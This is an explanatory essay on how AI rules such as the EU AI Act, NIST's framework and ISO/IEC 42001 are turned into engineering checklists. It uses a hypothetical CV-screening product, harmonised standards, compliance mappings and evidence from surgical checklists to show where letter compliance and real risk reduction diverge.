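# How AI rules become engineering checklists, and what is lost

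## The rules, and the words used for putting them into practice

Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) come from legislatures, standards bodies and the companies that build and use it. Most state broad duties, for example that a system should be accurate or that people should stay in control of it. Engineers cannot build from such duties, so lawyers, compliance staff and standards committees break them down into measures, tests and documents that engineers can complete and auditors can check. A company can complete every item on such a list and still leave people exposed to the harm the lawmakers wanted to prevent.

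Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text of July 2026). Spain's AI supervisory agency turns the article into 32 numbered documents in a non-binding guide for companies preparing to comply (AESIA, 2025). Document 32 consists of manuals in which the provider (the party that develops the system and puts it on the market) describes how the deployer (the party that uses the system) can interrupt it. An engineer's ticket based on that item would read something like "add a stop control to the operator's screen and describe it in the manual". The engineer can close the ticket, and an auditor can confirm that the control is there, without either of them learning whether the person at the screen will notice a bad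 decision in time to press stop.

### Law, voluntary frameworks and company policy

The AI Act is binding law. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk, and the Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, lists four levels. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict requirements; the Commission's examples include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. For limited-risk systems, the main duty is to tell people that AI is being used. The Act does not regulate the remaining systems, which pose minimal or no risk.

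A system is high-risk under the Act if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety check under an EU law listed in Annex I, as some medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers recruitment, education, credit and other fields. A provider can avoid high-risk status under Annex III by documenting that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only "a narrow procedural task". This exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people.

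Seven articles set out what a high-risk system has to satisfy:

- Article 9, risk management: the provider runs a continuous process for finding and reducing risks over the system's whole life.
- Article 10, data: the data sets for training, validation and testing meet quality criteria.
- Article 11, technical documentation: the provider draws up a file that demonstrates compliance.
- Article 12, record-keeping: the system can log events automatically.
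- Article 13, transparency: the deployer can understand what the system can and cannot do.
- Article 14, human oversight: people can monitor the system, override its output and stop it.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system reaches an appropriate level of each, and the provider declares the accuracy figures in the instructions for use.

Many of the AI Act's rules rest on words that call for judgement. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", according to the amended text marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, aai-institute's engineering guide to Article 15, starts by observing that the Act does not clearly define any of those three terms.

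Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it has to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act. For most uses in Annex III, such as CV-sorting software, the provider does this check itself. Within Annex III, only biometric systems currently require an outside body, according to a recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this year. For Annex I products, the provider follows the procedure in the safety law that covers the product.

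Once a system is in use, national authorities supervise it, with exceptions that are mostly the products of large technology companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Article 75, which makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Breaking the high-risk duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Article 15*, a summary by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. Authorities can also order a recall.

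Other frameworks are voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and has since added profiles that adapt it to particular kinds of AI. No regulator checks whether companies follow the framework, and it carries no penalty of its own, but a customer can write it into a contract. ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, written by committees of experts from national standards bodies. Private certification firms audit companies that want a certificate, and a company that fails the audit may lose a sale because it doesn't have one.

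Internal policy is the rulebook a company writes for itself, often to cover several outside rules at once. The company's own staff usually check compliance, and a failure may delay a release or lead only to an awkward meeting. A single rulebook is practical because the outside rules overlap. For example, The Art of Service, a compliance vendor, lists Article 14 alongside three controls from ISO/IEC 42001 and a NIST item on mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems that don't behave as intended. A company could use one stop control, and its page in the manual, as evidence for all of them.

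### When the AI Act applies

The Act came into force in 2024, but its duties start in stages. The amending regulation of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, most of which had been due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates. The table draws on both the timeline and the regulation, which is the source for the 2030 date.

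| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, and a duty on staff AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules then in application |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that generates sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
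| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The main reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards the Act relies on were not ready. These are technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request and that the EU then cites in its Official Journal. A provider that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume it meets the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Companies were waiting for the standards to learn what "appropriate" would mean in practice. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.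 The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development. Many member states were also late in setting up their supervisory authorities.

Articles 9 to 15 therefore bind nobody yet, so no one can measure their effect on the number of people harmed. Evidence about what happens when broad duties become checklists has to come from older rules, such as those on data protection and web accessibility.

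### Duties, controls, tests and evidence

A duty is what a law or policy requires, in its own words. For a company that sells CV-sorting software, one duty will be the "appropriate level of accuracy" in the European Commission's *Article 15*. A control is a specific measure the company adopts to meet the duty. It might run every new version of the software on the same few thousand past applications before release. A test is a procedure that produces a result somebody can record, in this case whether the new version ranks those applications at least as well as the old one. Evidence is the record the company can later show an auditor or regulator, here a dated report with the version number and score. A checklist is any list of controls, tests or documents whose items someone can mark done or not done.

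Companies write these items tersely. BAUER GROUP, a company that has put its unfinished internal documentation for the AI Act online, covers the accuracy duty with "Model metrics in CI/CD + documentation". CI/CD is the automated pipeline through which a software team tests and releases its code. An engineer can act on that line at once, which is harder to do with the Act's word "appropriate".

Letter compliance means satisfying every written item, whether or not harm falls. Intended risk reduction is the fall in harm that the lawmakers wanted. Fraunhofer FOKUS makes a similar distinction when it divides the ways of demonstrating compliance with Article 15 into two groups. The first group can be checked with a yes or no, and includes a record of the system's error rates and a completed report on robustness tests. The second requires someone to assess the circumstances, for example to decide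 whether the robustness tests covered all relevant scenarios and whether the system "performs reliably in real-world conditions". A provider could answer yes to everything in the first group even if its system performs badly in actual use.

Lawmakers themselves sometimes choose requirements that are easier to count. Until July 2026, Article 4 of the Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. The European Union concluded that this duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones most. Article 4 now requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support" literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A company can meet much of this duty by running a training course and recording attendance, whereas the old duty depended on what employees knew.

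### Five ways that compliance and protection part

Complying with the letter of a rule often reduces risk too. A company that tests its software because a checklist requires it may well find and fix a real fault. But there are five main ways in which compliance and risk reduction can occur without each other.

- Cases fall out of scope. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the start date, it may keep selling the same model to private customers without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. A CV sorter launched in November 2027 could still be rejecting applicants in 2029 on those terms.

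- A proxy measure replaces the aim. A proxy measure is something countable that stands in for what the rule is for. With "model metrics" as the item, a team can spend months raising its score on stored applications while the software gets no better at judging the people who apply next spring.

- Context drops away as the rule passes from one document to the next. *Article 12* has an itemised minimum for logs that applies only to remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. In BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, still a draft, the same items appear as the minimum for high-risk systems in general, so that an engineer working on a CV sorter would have to log a "reference database" that the product may not have.

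- Items go out of date. AESIA dated its guide December 2025 and warned that it would need updating once the amendment passed. That edition offers simplified technical documentation to small and medium-sized firms only; since July 2026 somewhat larger ones, which EU law calls small mid-caps, may use it too. A stale item of this kind costs a firm some paperwork, but one that lists last year's methods of attack could cost it a good deal more.

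- Companies produce evidence that nobody uses. Deployers have to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. A deployer can store every line for the full period and delete it on schedule without anyone having opened the file to look for errors.

### Four views of the checklist

People who study or practise this translation disagree about how much those failures matter and where they start. Defenders of checklists hold that a rule does nothing until someone turns it into items that a busy engineer can complete and an outsider can verify. A school of legal sociologists answers that organisations reshape the law as they implement it, through symbolic compliance, which means creating structures and documents that signal obedience without changing the practice the law targets. Other critics blame the wording of the duties, some of which nobody can measure as written. *How to Test for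 Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) accepts checklists for matters such as documentation but argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily assess whether human oversight is effective. Reformers want the rules to require either a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough for its use or a measured result, instead of completed checklist items.

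## How a legal duty becomes a control, a test and a document

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and ranks the applicants for a job. Recruitment is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so from December 2027 the company will have to meet Articles 9 to 15. Somebody has to turn those articles into tickets, the short task descriptions that software teams work from. Typically a lawyer splits each article into smaller requirements, and compliance staff look for a technical standard that explains how to meet them. Engineers then choose a control and a test, and a named person keeps the evidence.

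The table follows two tickets, one starting from Article 12, on logging, and the other from Article 9, on risk management. The articles and standards are real, but the company's choices are invented.

| Step | Logging (Article 12) | Risk management (Article 9) | Who decides | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | The system can record events automatically | The provider finds foreseeable risks and reduces them | Parliament and Council | Anything particular to recruitment |
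| Sub-requirement | Record every ranking, so that staff can trace a bad one | Find out whether the software marks down people with career breaks | Company lawyer, product manager | Events and risks that nobody thought of |
| Clause of a standard | ISO/IEC 42001, Annex B.6.2.8, until a European standard is ready | ISO/IEC 23894 (AI risk management), clause 6.4, until a European standard is ready | Standards committees | Anything particular to CVs |
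| Control | Save the score, software version, job and time for each application | Compare pairs of CVs before each release | Engineers | The reasons for a score; career breaks that the test CVs don't resemble |
| Test and pass condition | 500 dummy applications produce 500 complete entries | Of 1,000 pairs that differ only in a two-year break, at most 20 get different shortlisting results | Engineers, product manager | Whether anyone reads the log; whether 20 is low enough |
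| Evidence | Test report, sample of the log | Test report, signed entry in the list of risks | Compliance officer | Earlier runs that failed |
| Owner | Server engineer | Data scientist | Head of engineering | The power to hold back a release |

### The logging ticket

In Osborne Clarke's mark-up of the amended text, Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The log has to help people spot situations in which the system poses a risk or changes substantially, help the provider monitor the product after sale, and let the employer who uses the system check how it is running. The article doesn't define what counts as an event for recruitment software.

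Defining which events to log is difficult because a ranking tool rarely rejects anyone. It might rank 400 applicants, after which the recruiter reads the top 30 applications and the other 370 applicants hear nothing. If the engineer defines an event as "the software assigned a score", the log will hold 400 complete entries but won't show that the recruiter stopped at 30, which is when the other 370 lost their chance. Recording how far down the list the recruiter scrolled would fill the gap, but it would also mean monitoring the customer's staff, which the customer may refuse.

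The test in the table takes a few minutes and gives a yes or a no. It checks only that the chosen fields are there, so it would also pass if the team had chosen the wrong ones. If an applicant complains a year later that the software treated her unfairly, the log will show her score and the version that produced it. But an investigator who wants to know the reason for the score will need that old version and her CV to run the ranking again.

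Researchers at public institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden have thought about this problem. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, divide record-keeping into four items:

- a working logging system;
- version control, so that the company can reproduce an earlier state of the product;
- a history of the models and data sets that went into it;
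- a policy on how long to keep records and when to delete them, consistent with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

The second and third items would help the investigator, but the fourth may hinder the investigation, because the company may have had to delete the CV by then. All four items are controls. The list contains no test for record-keeping, so an auditor could tick every item without opening a log.

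The paper also cites Article 18 for the duty to keep logs. That duty is in Article 19, which requires logs to be kept for at least six months. Article 18 requires documentation to be kept for ten years. This is a small slip in a careful paper, but a compliance officer who copied the reference into a ticket would send the engineer to the wrong rule.

### The risk ticket

Article 9 leaves more for the provider to decide. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The Act doesn't specify these, so the provider has to choose a measure and a pass mark before it tests.

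The article also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If an employer decides to read no more than 30 CVs for each job, that limit may harm good applicants more than a flaw in the ranking would, and the provider may have little power over it.

In the example, someone at a planning meeting suggests that the software may mark down people who have spent time out of work. Women take more career breaks than men, so this could amount to sex discrimination. The data scientist writes 1,000 pairs of CVs, identical except that one CV in each pair shows a two-year break, and the team agrees that no more than 20 pairs may get different shortlisting results. If the test CVs resemble real ones, software that only just passes would change the result for about 2% of applicants with such a break. A lawyer might have wanted a limit of five pairs,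 and a sales manager might have accepted 50. The ticket will record the limit of 20 but probably not the team's reasons for choosing it.

Nobody at the meeting mentioned foreign degrees, so there is no ticket for them. A test with a clear pass condition can make such an omission harder to notice, because the release report shows that every listed test passed.

Buscemi and colleagues' list for risk management has eight controls and one test, which is continuous checking for anomalies and new hazards. Four of the nine items deal at least partly with whether the system counts as high-risk. Buscemi and colleagues say in the paragraph introducing the list that the remaining risk must be acceptable for the intended use, but none of the items requires anyone to make that judgement, which is the most difficult part of Article 9.

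Lawyers have more systematic ways of splitting up a duty. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies them to a voluntary code for companies that build general-purpose AI models. It interprets a commitment about who in a company is responsible for serious risks by considering the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose of the rule. It compares the result with good practice in other safety-critical industries. The study produces a detailed checklist for the measure that allocates four kinds of responsibility (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), but only a list of priorities for a neighbouring measure on promoting a healthy risk culture. It concentrates on responsibilities because they most needed clarifying, though they are also much easier to list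 than the elements of a culture.

### How European standards are supposed to help

The CV company had to choose its own events and pass marks partly because the European standards on logging and risk management don't exist yet. The European Commission formally requests such standards from two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. According to a Commission Q&A, Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as observers and leave the drafting to experts, who join through their national standards bodies.

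The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks for standards in ten areas. Its specific instruction on logging, only two sentences long, is that the standard should set specifications for record-keeping that cover everything in Article 12. On risk management, it adds only that risk combines the probability and severity of a harm, and that the process should run throughout the system's life, both of which are already in the Act. The Commission has therefore left the committee to decide which events a system should log and how much risk is too much.

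The committee can in turn leave much to companies. The request acknowledges that standards can't cover every intended purpose, and asks for at least "a range of technical solutions and options" for the provider to choose from. A logging standard could meet that condition without mentioning CVs.

Some of the request's general conditions favour items an auditor can check. Where applicable, a standard has to include "objectively verifiable criteria" and practical ways to assess whether a system meets them. It should also reflect the state of the art, which the request defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. Under that definition, a promising new way to detect bias in CV software might be left out until a later edition of the standard.

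Each standard also needs an annex, called Annex Z, that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements. If the standard covers a requirement only in part, the annex has to list what is missing. This may be the most useful page for the company's lawyer, because it shows where following the standard isn't enough.

The presumption of conformity applies only once the Commission has reviewed a finished standard and cited it in the Official Journal. In practice, the presumption shifts the burden of proof. If the company followed the standard, an authority that doubts the CV software has to show that it breaks the rules. Otherwise, the company has to show that its software meets them.

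Outsiders find this process hard to follow, and in November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised this with the Commission (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### EN 18286 and the standards still missing

By late October 2026, one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, had completed the process. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July. It became applicable on 14 October, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, also reports the standard's citation in the Journal, which the Commission announced on 19 October.

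EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. This is the set of written procedures, roles and checks through which a company controls how it makes its products. The public draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives a good idea of what the standard involves, although CEN and CENELEC renumbered its clauses before publication. The provider works out which rules apply to it and writes a strategy for complying with them. It assigns responsibilities, sets objectives and makes sure that its staff are competent. For its products, it needs procedures for the following:

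- design, verification and validation;
- data management;
- suppliers;
- changes to a system already on the market;
- monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents;
- correcting anything that doesn't conform.

*The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, explains how such a text becomes a list of tasks. The mandatory parts are the ones containing the word "shall". A compliance officer can turn each "shall" into a question and look for a record that answers it. At the CV company, one ticket might be "write down who approves changes to the ranking model". An auditor could then check whether that person approved the last ten changes.

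The introduction to CEN-CENELEC's draft equates quality with meeting every duty that the Act places on providers. A recruiter who asks about the quality of CV software probably wants to know whether it finds good candidates. The two meanings overlap where the Act requires good performance, as in its accuracy duty, but a system for managing compliance is different from a test of the product. The draft also describes how to consult interested parties, who for CV software could include job applicants, about fundamental rights. That description is in an annex labelled "informative", which in standards means that it offers guidance and creates no requirement.

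EN 18286 gives providers a clearer way to show that they comply with Article 17. It changes much less about the two tickets in the table, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that it "changes everything". The standard isn't specific to any sector, so the data scientist can't expect it to set a pass mark for career breaks, and separate standards will cover logging and risk management.

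Those standards are very late. CEN and CENELEC warned the Commission of significant delays in September 2024. The Commission replaced its original request in June 2025, ten weeks before the August deadline, which the two bodies missed. In October 2025 they adopted what they called exceptional measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, with the aim of making the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

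Each draft still goes out for public comment, but if the response is positive, the standards bodies skip the final vote and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. Companies may therefore build their products around a first edition with known faults. That may still be better for them than no standard, since they can revise a control when the next edition appears. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, was still a draft when Buscemi and colleagues wrote their paper. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, and if the remaining standards take longer, the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it again.

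Companies will also need to understand how these standards fit together. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a report that JTC 21 is preparing on this. The report will contain no requirements, and following it will give no presumption of conformity.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate isn't enough

A company can already obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers the organisation, or the part of it that the company submitted for audit. The auditor checks that the organisation has policies, assigned roles and a process for assessing risk, and that it regularly reviews its own work. The AI Act, however, applies to each system. If the company sells three high-risk products, one certificate could cover the work on all of them, but each product needs its own conformity assessment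 and technical file.

An organisation can be well run and still make a bad product. The auditor may find that the CV company assesses risks every quarter, records them and follows up on each one. The company's ranking model could still mark down people with foreign degrees if nobody considered that risk in the assessments.

The two sets of rules also have different aims. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation sets its own objectives for AI and manages both the risks to those objectives and the effects on other people. The Act aims to protect the health, safety and rights of people outside the organisation, whatever the organisation's objectives are. The Commission says in its questions and answers that it requested a new quality management standard instead of adopting the international one because of this mismatch in goals and definitions.

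EN 18286 is also about how an organisation works, so each product still needs its own assessment. But it starts from the provider's legal duties, and the draft connects the management system to the particular AI systems the provider intends to sell. An annex maps the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company certified to that standard should be able to reuse some of its paperwork.

### Mappings made without a common standard

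Until the standards arrive, anyone can publish a mapping, which is a list that connects the Act's articles to controls. Buscemi and colleagues published one of the more thorough mappings. They group the Act's duties under eleven headings, seven of which come from ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission before the Act. They then split each heading into smaller requirements and look for a recognised source, such as an ISO standard, the GDPR or an auditors' manual, that explains how to check them. They label every item as a control or a test, and record whether it concerns the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product.

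The full mapping has 66 items: 53 controls and 13 tests. Buscemi and colleagues regard the two as complementary because controls establish who is responsible and leave a record, while tests supply evidence of how the system behaves. But a company could satisfy four-fifths of the list, including all seven items under human oversight, by showing that certain arrangements exist. Some of the tests are also fairly undemanding, such as checking that the company encrypts its data.

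The mapping also adds duties. One item, taken from a UNESCO recommendation, is whether the company has appointed an independent ethics committee or officer. Another, from the auditors' manual, is whether users can switch AI functions on and off. The Act requires neither from the provider of a CV-screening system. Both may be good ideas, but an engineer who receives them as tickets labelled "AI Act" can't tell that they aren't law. Buscemi and colleagues do say that their list is neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, and that the Act could be divided in other ways. They illustrate the list with a system that the Swedish truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks inside vehicles.

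Other mappings divide the Act differently. In *EU AI Act*, Saxton (2026) compares the Act with a framework of controls for companies adopting AI. Saxton breaks the Act into 31 items and judges that the framework's controls meet 17 directly and 13 in part, with one out of scope. An AI tool helped to draft the comparison on 9 November 2026, and Saxton reviewed it the next day. Saxton discloses all this on the page, which makes it more useful than many. But a company that scores well on Saxton's 31 items still knows little about how it would do on Buscemi and colleagues' 66.

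*MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) argues that if every company makes its own mapping ad hoc, the results will be hard to compare across companies, sectors or countries. This is the main worry about mappings in the paper, which two of the same researchers wrote with colleagues from the University of Bologna and the Commission's AI Office. For example, two makers of CV software could both report passing their bias test, but one might have used pairs of CVs and the other a survey of recruiters. A supervisor would then have trouble saying which product was safer.

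The paper traces the problem to a division of labour between engineers and lawyers. An engineer assessing robustness will look for a benchmark and a number, while a lawyer reading the same legal article will think about obligations and the state of the art. Neither can easily tell whether the other's work is adequate. For many properties, including bias and accuracy, experts disagree on what level counts as compliance in a given setting. Much of the assessment will therefore depend on expert judgement, even when the final document shows only a tick.

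A trial with a bank in Luxembourg suggests what a mapping can miss. The researchers tested Berry, the bank's customer chatbot, for bias. They began with seven demographic categories, such as country of origin, and ended with eleven, an expansion they credit to involving people who deal with customers every day. The bank's customer service team then sketched more than a hundred test challenges in English, French and German, which led to thousands of test runs.

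The chatbot produced no openly discriminatory answers, but its safety filter refused some requests associated with particular communities as inappropriate and accepted very similar requests associated with others. The researchers hadn't designed the test to detect this. If the ticket had read "no discriminatory answers", the bank could have closed it and left some customers without help for no good reason. Instead, it decided to adjust the filter.

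In a second trial, with a start-up whose product helps companies assess data protection risks, the team had no data protection experts. The testers wrote the challenges themselves and assumed what the right answers were, so even a precise pass mark could be based on guesses.

The paper proposes a shared five-stage cycle (map, assess, report, learn, adapt) in which companies record the reasons for their choices as well as the results. This would make it easier to see where a mapping came from. The paper acknowledges that the cycle doesn't include instructions for turning a particular duty into a test, because it argues that it is too early to fix common thresholds. The trials had no comparison group, so they don't show that the method improves results.

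### The American route

In the United States, a company can start from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is already closer to a list of tasks. Its Govern function covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the system's purpose and setting, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers what the company does about the risks it finds. NIST divides these four functions into 72 subcategories, each a sentence or so long. It also publishes a Playbook that suggests actions for every subcategory, and in 2024 it added a Generative AI Profile with just over 200 numbered actions.

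If the CV software uses a language model, its makers could take a ticket from the framework in four steps:

1. The function is Measure.
2. Subcategory 2.11 calls for the organisation to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results.
3. Action MS-2.11-002 in the Generative AI Profile includes measuring how the system performs for different demographic groups.
4. The ticket reads "run 5,000 past applications through the new version and report the shortlisting rate for men and women".

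The numbering makes the ticket easy to trace to its source. But as with Article 9, somebody at the company still has to choose the groups and decide how large a difference is acceptable. The framework is voluntary, so the company can also skip the action.

NIST says that the Playbook isn't a checklist and that readers needn't follow all of it. Companies are supposed to pick the suggestions that suit their situation. NIST has continued to add material of this kind. In December 2025, for example, it released a preliminary draft profile on AI and cybersecurity that builds on its separate Cybersecurity Framework.

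State law can give companies a reason to follow NIST's documents more closely than NIST advises. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company can have a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The easiest way to prepare for that defence is to keep a record for each numbered action in the profile, which comes close to using it as a checklist.

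## The case for checklists

Companies have good reasons to treat NIST's Playbook as a checklist, even if NIST may not want them to. Suppose the head of engineering at the CV company has to plan next year's work, and her only instruction is that the software needs an "appropriate level of accuracy". She can't say how many people the work will take or which team should do it. The shortlisting test in the NIST example, however, might take three days per release. She can budget for that, assign it to a data scientist and ask to see the report.

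A specific checklist item also helps people outside the company. Customers can compare vendors that have all run the same test. An authority can prove that a company skipped a required test more easily than that its judgement was poor. Inside the company, even a junior engineer can point to the item when a sales manager wants to release early.

Some campaigners for AI legislation want precise requirements for similar reasons. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes binding federal safety standards for developers of the most advanced AI and disclosures centred on "auditable metrics". Developers would have to disclose material changes within four business days, which gives compliance officers a definite date to work to, as "promptly" would not.

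Small firms probably gain the most from checklists. A large vendor with 40 products can pay lawyers once to work out what a vague duty means, then apply the answer to all of them through its internal policy. A start-up needs the same advice but has only one product to use it on. A public checklist gives the start-up roughly the guidance the large vendor could have bought, provided the list is short enough for a small team to finish.

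### What detail costs and what it saves

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed the economics of this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He uses "standard" to mean a broad duty, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and "rule" to mean a precise one, such as a limit of 50 kilometres an hour. (A technical standard such as EN 18286 is closer to a rule in this sense.) Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a broad duty leaves drivers to judge for themselves and a court to decide afterwards whether they were right.

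Writing a rule usually takes more work than writing a broad duty, because somebody has to find the right answer in advance. But a broad duty takes more work to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to interpret it, and courts have to interpret it again in a dispute. That work recurs with every decision, while lawmakers write a rule only once, so a rule is worth writing when the same situation comes up often.

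Some invented figures show where the balance lies. Suppose a broad duty to test CV software for bias costs €100,000 to draft, and a detailed rule costs €600,000. Under the duty, each decision about whether a product complies costs €2,700, mostly in lawyers' fees. Under the rule, an engineer looks up the answer for €200. The rule costs €500,000 more to draft and saves €2,500 per decision, so the two forms cost the same after 200 decisions:

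break-even point = extra drafting cost ÷ saving per decision = €500,000 ÷ €2,500 = 200

| Number of decisions | Total cost of the broad duty | Total cost of the detailed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | €235,000 | €610,000 |
| 200 | €640,000 | €640,000 |
| 2,000 | €5,500,000 | €1,000,000 |

Kaplow also stresses that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. The figures don't include this effect. A start-up that can't afford €2,700 may guess what the broad duty means, and some of its guesses will be wrong.

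Kaplow separates the question of when someone decides what the law requires from how detailed the answer should be. A single pass mark for all CV software is a simple rule. A more complicated rule, with a different pass mark for each occupation, will fit more cases, but it takes more work to write and longer to look up.

### When the saving disappears

The example assumes that the rule is always right. Suppose instead that it is wrong in 30% of cases, because the drafters had office jobs in mind and companies also use the software to hire drivers and nurses. If the engineers notice these cases and call a lawyer, the average cost per decision rises from €200 to €1,010. The rule then needs about 296 decisions to pay for itself, which may still be acceptable.

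If nobody notices the wrong answers, the result is much worse. Suppose each one does €10,000 of harm to applicants. The average cost per decision is then €3,200, compared with €2,700 for asking a lawyer every time (assuming the lawyer is always right), so the rule loses an average of €500 per decision.

When technology changes quickly, a rule may become obsolete before it pays for itself. Suppose companies make 150 of these decisions a year, and each new edition of the rule costs another €500,000. An edition that lasts five years covers 750 decisions, well above the 200 it needs to pay for itself. If new kinds of software make it obsolete after one year, it covers only 150.

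In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) conclude that regulators of the most advanced AI should mostly start with broad principles. They accept that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce. But they think the risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are too new for anyone to write good rules about them. They want regulators to build their own expertise and closely supervise how developers apply the principles, and they think regulators should probably move towards more specific rules over time.

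Schuett and colleagues' advice assumes, among other things, that developers of frontier AI can cope with regulatory uncertainty. This is plausible for a company with a large legal department, but much less so for a start-up that sells CV software. The researchers acknowledge that more rules might be better if their assumptions don't hold.

### The surgical safety checklist

The best-known evidence that a checklist can prevent harm comes from hospitals. The World Health Organization (WHO) developed a surgical checklist of 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. For example, the team checks that it has the right patient and the right body part, and that nobody has left a sponge inside the patient. Everyone also introduces themselves by name and role.

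Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They recorded patient outcomes before the hospitals adopted it, told local investigators about weaknesses they had found, helped train staff, and then recorded outcomes again. The death rate fell by almost half.

Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the checklist. From July 2010, the health ministry in Ontario, Canada, required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before each hospital adopted its checklist with three months afterwards, and found no significant change in deaths or complications.

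| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario study |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in one province |
| Size, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5% fell to 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65%, no significant change |
| Complications | 11.0% fell to 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82%, no significant change |
| Adherence | Patients who received all six tracked safety steps rose from 34.2% to 56.7% | Hospitals reported using a checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010 |

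The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklist may have had a modest benefit. But an effect as large as the one in the eight hospitals is very unlikely, and the Ontario study was big enough to detect one.

One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals reported using the list without using it properly. The province required no formal team training before public reporting began, although nearly all the hospitals ran some educational programme. Urbach and colleagues cite a 2012 study by van Klei and colleagues of a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the list in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death fell sharply for those patients and didn't fall for the others. But teams may be more likely to skip items when a patient is already in danger, so the difference probably overstates the benefit of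 completing the list.

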